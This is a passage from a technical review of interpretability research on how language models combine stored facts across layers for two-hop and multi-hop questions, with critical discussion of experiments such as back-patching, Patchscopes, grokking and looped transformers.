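The researchers also back-patched the text versions of the questions to check whether extra computation alone could explain the gains. The text versions gained less than the image versions in about 79 percent of the comparisons, which supports their view that image tokens benefit from reaching the lower layers in a more text-like form. But accuracy on some text tasks was already 97 to 99 percent, which left little room for improvement. On factual recall, the text versions gained more than the image versions for over half of the layer pairs in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

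Repeating the procedure usually reduced accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues think each repetition makes the hidden states less like those the layers received during training. So running more passes through the same layers doesn't necessarily give a model more useful reasoning steps.

### A clearer case of a late first hop

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that a late first hop can cause failures. They compared vision-language models with the text models underlying them. For example, the vision-language model received a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier, the text model received the glacier's name, and both had to name the country it is in. The researchers excluded images that the vision-language model couldn't identify, so a failure to recognise the glacier can't explain a wrong answer.

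Eleven of the 14 vision-language models answered fewer questions correctly than their text counterparts. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for instance, scored 23 percent, compared with 41 percent for the Llama model inside it. To find out at which layer the entity becomes readable, Venhoff and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of each layer in five models. In three LLaVA models with large accuracy losses, the classifier worked poorly in early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, it worked well in all layers.

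The researchers then intervened on questions that the text model answered correctly and the LLaVA model got wrong. They took the outputs of early MLP sublayers from the text model, whose prompt named the entity, and inserted them into the LLaVA model at the most promising position. This corrected 35 percent of the wrong answers on average. Inserting such outputs at random positions corrected 16 percent, and back-patching between fixed ranges of layers corrected 13 percent.

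The 16 percent doesn't measure luck alone, because the randomly placed outputs came from a model that had read the right name, and some may already have contained the answer. The 35 percent has the same problem. It shows that the early MLP outputs contain something useful, but not that the LLaVA model was missing only the entity. With 100 questions per model, the difference between 13 and 16 percent is too small to be informative.

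Back-patching repaired only 13 percent of the failures, which is still a problem for the simplest version of the explanation. If the LLaVA models' only difficulty were recognising the glacier too late, returning later image states to earlier layers should have repaired more. But the chosen layers may have been poor choices, or the early layers may not have been able to use the returned states.

Balesni and colleagues speculate about why this could happen in text models too. During training, a model learns to produce "John Lennon" as the answer to one question and separately learns to answer other questions that start from his name. A representation suited to producing his name may be a poor input for looking up his wife, so the second lookup could fail even if that representation appeared early enough. If they are right, this would explain why moving a state to a lower layer often isn't enough.

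### Failures with an early bridge entity

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the Patchscopes analysis on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, using queries from the dataset of Biran and colleagues. They called a failure *inconsistent* if the model could use the same fact as a second hop in at least one other query, and *incorrect* if it failed in every such query. For example, if a model fails to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but can name the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy", another John Lennon song, the failure is inconsistent.

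In the table, each percentage is the share of queries in which Patchscopes decoded the entity, followed by the average first layer.

| | Bridge at t1 | Bridge at t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, correct | 63%, layer 6.3 | 68%, layer 13.2 | 57%, layer 18.8 |
| Llama 3, inconsistent | 75%, layer 6.0 | 60%, layer 9.8 | 23%, layer 20.7 |
| Llama 3, incorrect | 49%, layer 8.2 | 18%, layer 21.1 | 18%, layer 18.0 |
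| Qwen2.5, correct | 71%, layer 4.3 | 53%, layer 7.9 | 71%, layer 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5, inconsistent | 74%, layer 4.7 | 64%, layer 9.5 | 39%, layer 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5, incorrect | 47%, layer 5.1 | 19%, layer 13.5 | 25%, layer 11.4 |

A late second hop does not easily explain the inconsistent cases. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appears at t1 slightly earlier and more often than in correct cases, and it also reaches t2 earlier. In Qwen2.5, it appears only 0.4 layers later at t1 and 1.6 layers later at t2. The model can also use the second fact in another query. Yet the answer is decodable at t2 much less often than in correct cases.

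The incorrect cases fit the original explanation better. When Patchscopes finds the bridge entity at t2 in Llama 3, it does so at layer 21.1 on average, which leaves only about a third of the layers for the second hop. But this average comes from only 18 percent of the incorrect cases. In the other 82 percent, Patchscopes doesn't find the bridge entity at t2, so the main difficulty may be that the entity never reaches t2.

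Yao and colleagues therefore also tried copying a hidden state from t1 directly to t2, as if attention had carried it there. This repair tended to work better for incorrect cases, while back-patching worked better for inconsistent ones. They conclude that incorrect cases fail because the bridge entity doesn't reach the last token, and inconsistent cases fail because its signal is too weak when it arrives.

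The contrast between the repairs supports two kinds of failure, but the evidence doesn't justify the label "weak signal". Back-patching moves a state to an earlier layer, where the model can process it further, so its success doesn't show that the original signal was weak. The first hop also seems less reliable in incorrect cases, where Patchscopes finds the bridge entity at t1 only about half the time, so poor transfer may be only part of the problem.

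*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that lower layers sometimes recall the relevant entities too weakly, and that back-patching makes them more likely to recall the answer by inserting a more developed state. This explanation doesn't require the second hop to start too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) emphasises that upper layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved correctly. Both accounts fit the inconsistent cases better than a delayed first hop does.

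### When late information strengthens the wrong answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu and colleagues propose that late information can also strengthen the wrong answer. They examined queries with the other word order, such as "Imagine's performer's spouse is", and compared correct answers with failures in which the model gave the bridge entity, John Lennon. To trace the cause, they used *logit flow*, which follows contributions to a predicted word's logit through the model's layers and positions. The method builds on their importance score for individual neurons.

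In the failed queries, the last token drew strongly on information from the high layers at "performer". The model had already identified Lennon by those layers, so the information strongly supported his name. But it reached the last token above the layers where the model retrieves facts about Lennon and combines them with "spouse". It therefore raised the score for "John Lennon" more than the score for "Yoko Ono".

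Biran and colleagues give a different explanation. In their account, the upper layers may lack the fact about Lennon's marriage, which would leave the model with no good candidate for the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may already have retrieved Ono, but a late boost makes Lennon's name score higher.

Their proposed remedy, *back attention*, lets lower layers attend to hidden states from higher ones. The model has to compute those states first, since higher layers run after lower ones. Back attention uses attention weights to select what the lower layers receive, whereas back-patching overwrites one token's state at a layer the researcher chooses. Yu and colleagues report that back attention improves accuracy, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. Access to a representation of Lennon could help the lower layers retrieve a missing fact, or it could strengthen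 an answer that scored lower than his name.

The type of wrong answer is more informative. Yu and colleagues chose failures in which the model named the bridge entity, so their explanation applies most directly to those. This was the most frequent of the error types that Li and colleagues described. But a late boost for Lennon can't explain why a model would name someone other than Lennon or Ono.

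## What do models trained on controlled facts show about the second hop?

Experiments on existing language models can't fully rule out shortcuts when a model succeeds, or weakly learned facts when it fails. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts. They then know which facts and combinations the training data contained, so the model can't have memorised the answer to a new combination. But most of these models are small and learn random links between symbols, so the results may not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

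### Composing facts long after memorising them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. They trained a small transformer on all of these facts, and on two-hop questions built from only 95 percent of them. The model has had to combine these *practised* facts with others. It learned the remaining 5 percent, the *isolated* facts, only on their own. Each two-hop question consists of three tokens (the source entity and two relations), and the model has to produce the target entity.

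After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer model answered over 99 percent of its training questions correctly. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about practised facts correctly. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these new questions rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

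Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. The experiment had 7.2 two-hop training questions for each practised fact, 273,600 in total. Memorising them along with the single facts takes 313,600 entries. A model that composes facts stores each single fact at most twice, in the lower layers for first hops and in the upper layers for second hops, so it needs at most 80,000 entries. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and so favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the improvement came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop questions per fact. Adding more facts at the same ratio made no difference.

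The researchers combined the logit lens with activation patching to see how the trained model composes facts. By layer 5, the hidden state at the first relation represents the bridge entity. Layers 6 to 8 then combine it with the second relation to find the target.

When grokking began, the bridge entity already ranked high in the layer 5 state, but changing this state hardly affected the answer. The state's influence grew only as the model learned to answer new questions. So for part of training, the model computed a readable bridge entity but still answered mostly from memory.

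The failure on isolated facts has a similar explanation. These facts never appear as second hops during training, so storing them in the upper layers wouldn't reduce the training loss. The first hop still works, since Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge entity at layer 5 in these questions too. This supports one premise of the "hopping too late" explanation, that upper layers can't retrieve some facts. But here the bridge entity appears in the same layer whether the model succeeds or fails, so a delay can't be the cause.

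A comparison task supports this account. Working out which of two people is older also takes two facts, but the model can look up both ages at the same time. A model trained on such comparisons retrieved both ages in its lower layers, and it also succeeded on isolated facts. The difficulty therefore lies in retrieving one fact after another, not in using two facts.

### Only a new second hop fails

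Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs, so their accuracy scores can't show which hop fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same kind of data and an eight-layer model, but tests all four combinations. After 3.5 million training steps, the results were:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
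| Practised | Isolated | near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | near zero |

The model can therefore use a fact it has never had to combine with others for the first hop, but not for the second. If it has learned "The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" only as a single fact, it will fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", however much it has practised using the fact about the song in combination with others. It will usually succeed if it has learned the fact about the song only on its own but has practised combining the fact about the marriage with others.

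As in the earlier model, the transition between the hops occurs at layer 5. By that layer, the logit lens gives the bridge entity a high probability at the first relation. At the second relation, the relation's own token then starts to become less probable and the target more probable.

For the second hop to work with any first hop, the upper layers need the same representation of the bridge entity however the model reached it. A model could represent Lennon one way after "the performer of Imagine" and another way after "the performer of Jealous Guy", and a lookup that works for one might fail for the other. To test this, the researchers took a two-hop question from the training set and replaced its layer 5 bridge state with a state from another fact that leads to the same entity. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that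 an answer already stored there couldn't help.

Early in training, these replacements usually made the model answer incorrectly. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions made of practised facts. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy on isolated first hops rose. Because each kind of replacement began to work as the matching accuracy rose, the timing is less likely to be a coincidence, though it doesn't prove that the shared representation caused the improvement. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the bridge state with random noise, so the model needs this state.

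### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains why the upper layers don't learn isolated facts, even though they take part in every single-fact question. When the model processes "The spouse of John Lennon is", the lower layers retrieve Ono, and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. Training on the fact therefore teaches the upper layers to output Ono when they receive Ono, not to retrieve her when they receive Lennon.

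A two-hop question requires that second ability, because Lennon is only available from layer 5. The two-hop training questions taught the upper layers to retrieve practised facts from a bridge entity, but the upper layers never had to do this for isolated facts. Only a new second hop fails, because first hops take place in the lower layers, which learned every fact from the single-fact questions.

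The researchers checked this by blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the relation from attending to the entity. This severely hurt performance in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8, as one would expect if the model had already found the answer. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first, where the bridge entity is. Blocking the lower layers had little effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

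They also fitted a linear formula that predicts the final hidden state at the last relation from the state at the same position in layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. The researchers take this to mean that the model handles single facts by linear mapping and two-hop questions by non-linear reasoning. The result for single facts is good evidence that the answer has already formed by layer 5, but the comparison is weaker evidence that two-hop reasoning is non-linear. In two-hop questions, the layer 5 state at the second relation doesn't yet contain the bridge entity, so no formula, linear or not, could predict the target from that state alone.

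### A missing fact or a missing skill?

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* concludes that the failure doesn't come from missing knowledge, while Wang and colleagues say that the upper layers don't store the necessary facts. These diagnoses are largely compatible. The model stores the isolated facts, since it answers the single-fact questions. Its upper layers also have the general ability to continue from a bridge entity, since they do so with practised facts, but they can't retrieve the isolated facts this way. One could describe this failure as either a missing copy of the fact in those layers or an untrained piece of reasoning.

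The researchers gave layers 6 to 8 of the trained model extra training on the isolated facts, using hidden states for the entity and the relation as input instead of words. Accuracy on both failing groups improved substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions about isolated facts. This shows that the problem is in the upper layers, but it doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions, because the training both taught those layers to work from a bridge state and gave them their own copy of the facts.

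Another experiment suggests that the copy isn't enough. The researchers gave the model additional training in which they fed the upper four layers *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for the entity and the relation when they appear as words in a prompt. Accuracy on a practised fact followed by an isolated one rose from near zero to almost 100 percent. But accuracy on an isolated fact followed by a practised one was only about 6 percent, compared with over 80 percent after standard training, and accuracy on two isolated facts was about 4 percent. The researchers think the extra training disturbed the shared representation of each entity. If so, the second hop requires both that the upper layers can retrieve the fact and that the bridge entity reaches them in a form they can use.

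### Running the same layers twice

A *looped transformer* could meet both conditions because it runs the same layers more than once before answering. In an eight-layer model, for example, the upper four layers can use the same parameters as the lower four. A fact learned in the first pass is then available in the second, and both passes have to accept the same kind of input. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing parameters lets a model combine isolated facts, though the model learned this much more slowly than it learned to combine practised facts.

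*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the test with two architectures and with both invented and real facts. All scores are for new two-hop questions.

| Looped model and facts | Both practised | Only second isolated | Only first isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented | 100% | 83% | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real | 100% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
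| Llama-style, real | 99% | 74% | 98% | 62% |

The groups that failed under standard training improve greatly, but questions with two isolated facts remain the hardest. The exact scores are uncertain, but elsewhere the study reports that the GPT-style model with invented facts scores about 80 percent when only the first fact is isolated and about 60 percent when both facts are. Looped models with more layers also do better on isolated second hops.

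The looped models do represent the bridge entity in a form closer to their input. The researchers compared the layer 5 state of a bridge entity with the layer 1 state of the same entity named in a prompt. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors in unrelated directions. The average was 0.81 in the looped model and −0.003 in the standard one. In the standard model, the vector for "Lennon" as the result of the first hop therefore has almost nothing in common with the vector for "Lennon" as an input. Balesni and colleagues suspected such a mismatch in large language models.

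The real facts come from a part of Wikidata with unusually many links between entities. The researchers chose it because a model learns to combine even practised facts only if there are enough two-hop questions per fact, and they put the minimum at about 5.4. The ratio is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a standard collection of multi-hop questions. The looped models had far more practice than that collection would have given them, so their scores don't show how well looping works on ordinary text.

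### Two invented facts in a large language model

Balesni and colleagues tested invented facts in much larger models that had already been fully trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. They held back the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs as a test.

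All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was at chance level. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check whether the models were narrowly missing the answer. They weren't, because they gave the correct city about the same probability as a city from another test question.

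Every test question combined two facts that were isolated in the sense used in the smaller experiments, and the results of those experiments predict failure in this case. The ratio of two-hop questions to facts in training was also only 0.5, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge may have been too low to encourage composition.

The researchers then tested whether the order in which facts were stored across layers explained the failure. If facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half of the questions would have their second fact stored in an earlier layer than the first, so order alone couldn't explain a complete failure. To remove the problem, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts, and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions and repeated the whole cycle once. Test performance stayed close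 to chance.

This is strong evidence against the simplest layer explanation, that a fact only has to be stored in a high enough layer. The upper layers are also unlikely to have merely passed on a finished answer, since the lower layers were frozen while the model learned the second facts. A mismatch in format could still explain the result, because the upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that contained her name. However, the staged training also made the model worse at single facts and at written reasoning, which makes the result harder to interpret.

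Balesni and colleagues also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, at the last token of the entity's description, but neither version of this improved the two-hop answers. One version increased the probability that the logit lens gave to the bridge entity. The other made the hidden state more similar to the entity's input embedding, which addresses the format mismatch directly.

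But both also failed to produce the bridge entity on the test questions. The models learned to represent it for the training questions but remained near chance on new ones. In the logit lens version, the loss on test questions was around 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the right name. The experiment therefore shows that the first hop is hard to teach this way, but not whether a well-formed bridge entity would have made the second hop work.

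### One invented fact and one real one

The results changed when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to combine the new fact with one from its original training, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Since Nadia doesn't exist, the model can't have memorised a link between her and Odersky.

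Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model answered about 20 percent of two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It had learned nearly all of the invented facts but only about 65 percent of the real ones. If all its correct answers involved real facts it had learned, it combined the two facts in roughly 30 percent of the cases where it had learned both. That rate is well above chance and is some of the clearest evidence that a pretrained model can do latent two-hop reasoning.

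Balesni and colleagues found the contrast surprising and left it unexplained. It matches the pattern in the small models, which can use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second. During its original training, the model may have learned to use the fact about Scala in many combinations, whereas it saw Hay's birthplace only in fine-tuning. Practice on two-hop questions can't explain the success, because this time the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the invented single facts.

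The decisive test would pair a real first fact with an invented second one. If the small models are a good guide, the model should fail. Balesni and colleagues conclude more broadly that models succeed whenever one of the facts is real, but they tested only invented first facts, and only in Llama 3 8B.

They also found some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training result is weaker evidence for two hops because, as the researchers point out, a document that mentions Russ and later Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its parameters, so success doesn't depend on which layers store them.

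### How much training each extra hop requires

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *CaKE*, extended the invented-fact method to three and four hops in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", which linked 500 fictional people through 20 relations. The people formed five tiers, and every fact led from one tier to the next, so each fact always appeared at the same place in a chain. The test questions were new combinations of facts, each of which the model had already practised at that place.

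The researchers increased the number of training questions in large steps until the model answered more than 80 percent of the test questions correctly. The last column gives the total number of training questions, including easier ones, when they trained the model on two-hop questions first and added longer chains in stages.

| Hops | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Needed when training in stages |
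|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | not applicable |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 72,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 232,000 |

Each extra hop required ten times as many questions. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops required five times as many questions as two, and four hops required four times as many as three. Yao and colleagues conclude that the number of questions required grows exponentially, although they tested only three chain lengths and didn't look for the smallest number that would suffice for two hops.

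The growth comes mainly from the number of possible relation combinations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. The chains were still four hops long, so length alone can't explain the growth.

The model needed less training when it was trained in stages, because it could build on lookups it had already learned. Mixing easier and harder questions from the start helped much less, so the order of training mattered as well as the inclusion of easier questions.

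Extra hops also required more layers. The researchers used activation patching on the four-hop model and found that the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second in the second and third layers, and later ones in higher layers. They then trained shallower models in the smaller world. With three layers, accuracy was 96 percent on two hops, 55 percent on three and 38 percent on four. With five layers, accuracy was 100 percent on two and three hops and 95 percent on four.

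Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for k hops, assuming that the attention weights don't depend on the source entity:

L ≥ k / (8 p d H)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the length of the hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads. For a fixed layer design, the bound requires depth to eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops for some sets of relations. It is too weak to be useful for short chains. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of the 12-layer model (d = 768, H = 12), the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't require a second layer until k exceeds that number. The evidence that four hops need more layers than two comes from the experiments.

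### Ten hops in a looped transformer

Looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, adds depth without adding parameters. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that Kohli and colleagues trained on chains of up to 13 hops. The model runs the same four layers six times. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and training rewards only the final answer. The model has to retrieve every intermediate entity from its parameters.

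The researchers trained simple classifiers to read these entities from the hidden states. The entities became readable in the order of the chain, and each loop let the model solve chains two or three hops longer. The model reached 80 percent accuracy on six-hop chains after four loops and on 12-hop chains after six. Running more loops than in training helped only a little. Four versions of the model, including three that the researchers trained, solved chains of at most 14 to 17 hops within ten loops.

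To test whether the model uses the readable entities, they patched hidden states in ten-hop chains. Before a given loop, they found the last entity in the unbroken series of readable ones. They replaced part of its hidden state with the same part from another chain, which had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. This part covered only the directions that the classifiers use to tell entities apart, which span 199 of the 768 dimensions.

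If the model continues from this entity, its answer should change to the other chain's answer. When the researchers patched before loops two to five, this happened in 79 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the loop. Equally large changes in random directions produced that answer in only 10 to 21 percent of cases. After one more loop, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed too, so the patch seems to have changed the answer through the remaining steps rather than by inserting it directly.

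The patch might still have carried over something about the other chain besides its current entity. To test this, Massoli and colleagues took states from chains that had reached the *same* entity through different relations. If the model continues only from the entity, exchanging these states should not change the answer. The answer stayed the same in 99.57 to 99.87 percent of cases when they exchanged the entity directions, and in 98.33 to 99.52 percent when they exchanged the whole state. The answer therefore depends on the entity and almost never on the route to it. This extends the replacement test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* from two hops to ten.

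The patching results come from a single model trained on a small world of 200 entities and 2,000 facts. Its training included 15,000 chains of each length, so nearly every fact probably appeared at many places in a chain. The experiment shows that looping lets a model reuse its lookups many times, but it doesn't test the harder case of a fact that the model has never had to combine with others.

The intermediate entities would also have been easy to miss. When the researchers stopped the model after each loop and applied its own output step at the answer position, the top word was rarely an earlier entity in the chain. Excluding the entity just before the answer, this happened in at most 6.7 percent of the six-hop and 12-hop chains. The classifiers found the entities because they read other positions and could learn how the model represents them there.

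Massoli and colleagues also measured how long a single lookup takes. They trained separate looped models on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people and read each fact with a version of the tuned lens. In models with eight loops, the readings reached 95 percent of their final quality after about 48, 69 and 84 percent of the loops, respectively, so storing more facts delayed retrieval. In a multi-hop question, this delay could leave fewer loops for the later steps. But the delay depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers trained models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop.

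## Can the final answer become readable before the intermediate step?

In the looped transformer, the intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. But *Layer-Order Inversion*, a January 2026 paper, reports that in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable in a lower layer, on average, than the first bridge entity. The paper calls this *layer-order inversion* and argues that models don't generally work through such questions one hop at a time. The result is a problem for a strict step-by-step account, but accidental readings and guesses from the wording of the question could explain much of it.

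### What a strict order predicts

In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe latent reasoning as a staged process in which a model computes and transforms intermediate results layer by layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* states a strict version, in which a particular group of layers carries out each hop, taking an entity and a relation and returning the next entity.

*Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives a three-hop example that asks for the head of state of the country where the singer Betty Carter's genre of music originated. The chain runs from Betty Carter to jazz, then to the United States, then to its president. A model that finds the United States by looking up where jazz comes from must represent jazz first, so each entity in the chain should become readable at a later layer than the one before it.

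This also applies across tokens. If the president is already present at the last token of the question in layer 4, and jazz doesn't appear at any token until layer 5, the model can't have derived the president from jazz.

*Layer-Order Inversion* also tests whether the entities appear in order at the last token alone. This test is weaker because a model could complete the early hops at "Betty Carter" and pass only the result to the last token. The two-hop pathway that Biran and colleagues described doesn't require the bridge entity to appear at the last token.

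### The answer moves ahead on four hops

The questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing whether a model can use facts that researchers have edited into it. Its main part contains more than 9,000 questions of two to four hops, each with three phrasings and a record of every fact in the chain (*MQuAKE*, 2023). Most earlier studies of hop order used two-hop questions built from fixed templates.

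The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B. They kept the questions for which a model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly. Using the same setup as Biran and colleagues, they then applied Patchscopes to the last token of the source entity and the last token of the question. The table gives the average first layer at which each entity was readable.

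| Model and hops | Correct cases | First bridge, at the source entity | Answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, two | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, three | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, four | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Only one of the six rows shows an inversion. In Llama 3, the answer's lead grows with the number of hops, as the paper claims. In GPT-J, the answer becomes readable after the first bridge entity in every row, about four layers after on four hops. The four-hop row has only 42 questions, so this is weak evidence against the claim.

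The averages in the two columns may cover different questions, so the researchers also compared the two entities question by question in Llama 3, using only questions where both were readable. The answer became readable first in 37 percent of 258 two-hop questions, 46 percent of 185 three-hop questions and 70 percent of 116 four-hop questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last figure is 61 to 77 percent, so a few extreme cases can't explain the inversion.

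The 37 percent of two-hop questions in which the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity is harder to interpret. On average, the answer appears more than five layers after the bridge entity, and the paper reports no inversion on two hops. Either models often skip the bridge entity even on two hops, or the first readable layer is too noisy a measure to order two entities reliably.

### Recalling widely, then selecting

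*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes a *recall-and-extract* framework, in which a model recalls many entities and then selects among them rather than following a single chain. In this framework, MLPs in the lower layers recall entities that the context makes likely, including some that are several hops away. In the higher layers, attention at the last token selects the information that answers the question. The paper adapts the framework from an earlier account of how models retrieve single facts.

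A model can recall facts through the layers at one token, as when a representation of jazz leads to the United States. It can also recall them across tokens, because each new word makes some entities more likely. By the end of the question, the model has read "head of state", "country" and "Betty Carter", which together may suggest an American president even if the model never represented jazz.

The paper expresses this as a sum over possible routes to the answer:

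P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

Suppose a model gives the hop-by-hop route a weight of 0.6 and a direct route a weight of 0.4. If each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, the hop-by-hop route is right with probability 0.64 on two hops and 0.41 on four. Suppose the direct route is right with probability 0.3 in both cases. It then supplies 24 percent of the correct answer's total probability on two hops and 33 percent on four. Longer chains would therefore depend more on direct recall, even if the model's preference between the routes stayed the same. The researchers don't estimate these weights for real models, so the formula describes their idea without testing it.

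They did test whether the early information affects the answer:

1. They ran the model on a question and recorded the probability of the correct answer.
2. They added random noise to the embedding of the source entity, such as "Betty Carter", and ran the model again.
3. They repeated the first run but replaced one internal value, at one token and layer, with the value from the noisy run. The drop in the correct answer's probability measured how much that value mattered.

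In GPT-J, replacing low-layer values at the last few tokens reduced the probability more than replacing values at the source entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, changes at the last tokens had much weaker effects than changes at the source entity. Replacing the output of high-layer attention at the last token also had a clear effect that grew with the number of hops, which fits late selection.

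The researchers hypothesize that the low-layer effect is an "intuition-like" signal that biases the choice of answer. But neither model shows an early answer that also strongly influences the output. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions is readable early, but the effects at the last tokens are weak. GPT-J has strong effects, but its four-hop answer isn't readable until layer 9.5 on average.

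The intervention also detects only information that depends on the source entity. If Llama 3 guesses a president from the words "head of state" and "country", the guess will be the same with or without noise on "Betty Carter", so replacing one copy of it with the other will have no effect. Such a guess would explain the weak effects in Llama 3, but those effects don't show whether the guess influences the final answer.

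The researchers use the same framework to offer two explanations for why models fail multi-hop questions even when they know each individual fact. In failed questions, Patchscopes decoded the later entities less often in the low layers, especially at the last token, which the researchers attribute to insufficient recall. In the high layers, the correct answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities, which they attribute to insufficient selection. But a step-by-step account predicts the same results, because a model that fails at any hop is less likely to represent the entities that follow.

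### How accidental readings produce early layers

A single lucky reading is enough to set the first layer at which an entity appears. If each layer has a one-in-five chance of producing the answer's name by luck, the first lucky reading will come at about the fifth layer on average, whatever the hidden state contains. If the chance is one in fifty, the probability of a lucky reading in the first ten layers is only 18 percent. Common names, which are more likely to be produced by luck, will therefore tend to appear early.

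*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the number of possible answers can affect the results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on facts about invented people, with the attributes shuffled so that a person's name gave no clue. They then used Patchscopes to describe the trained model's hidden states with a copy of the model that had never seen these facts. The copy named the right favourite sport in 24 percent of cases and the right board game in 27 percent, but the right food in 0 percent and the right drink in 1 percent. The researchers attribute the successes to chance, because there are few common sports and board games and Patchscopes makes one attempt for each layer of the copy.

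The averages in *Layer-Order Inversion* also suggest that some readings were lucky. On three-hop questions, Patchscopes first decoded the answer at the last token of the source entity at about layer 2.6 in both models, but it didn't decode the source entity there until layer 5.3 in Llama 3 and 5.7 in GPT-J. A model is unlikely to retrieve a fact three hops away from an entity before it has assembled that entity's name.

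To remove accidental readings, the researchers compared each generated text with the original question, using a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences. One filter dropped the least similar 90 percent of texts across the whole dataset. The other kept only the most similar 10 percent for each question. Milder filters barely changed the results. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, these two had the following effect:

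| Filter | First bridge | Answer | Answer's lead in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | 4.24 | 1.37 |
| Across the dataset | 5.93 | 5.76 | 0.17 |
| Within each question | 5.88 | 5.10 | 0.78 |

With filtering, the final answer still becomes readable before the first bridge entity, but the first filter removes nearly 90 percent of its lead. Even a lead of zero would be a problem for the strict account, which predicts that the answer comes three hops after the first bridge entity. On two-hop questions, however, the filtered answer still comes about six layers after the bridge entity.

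However, the filters can't reliably separate answers the model worked out from answers it guessed. They keep texts that resemble the question, and a description of an American president resembles a question about a head of state in either case.

### A guess from the relation words

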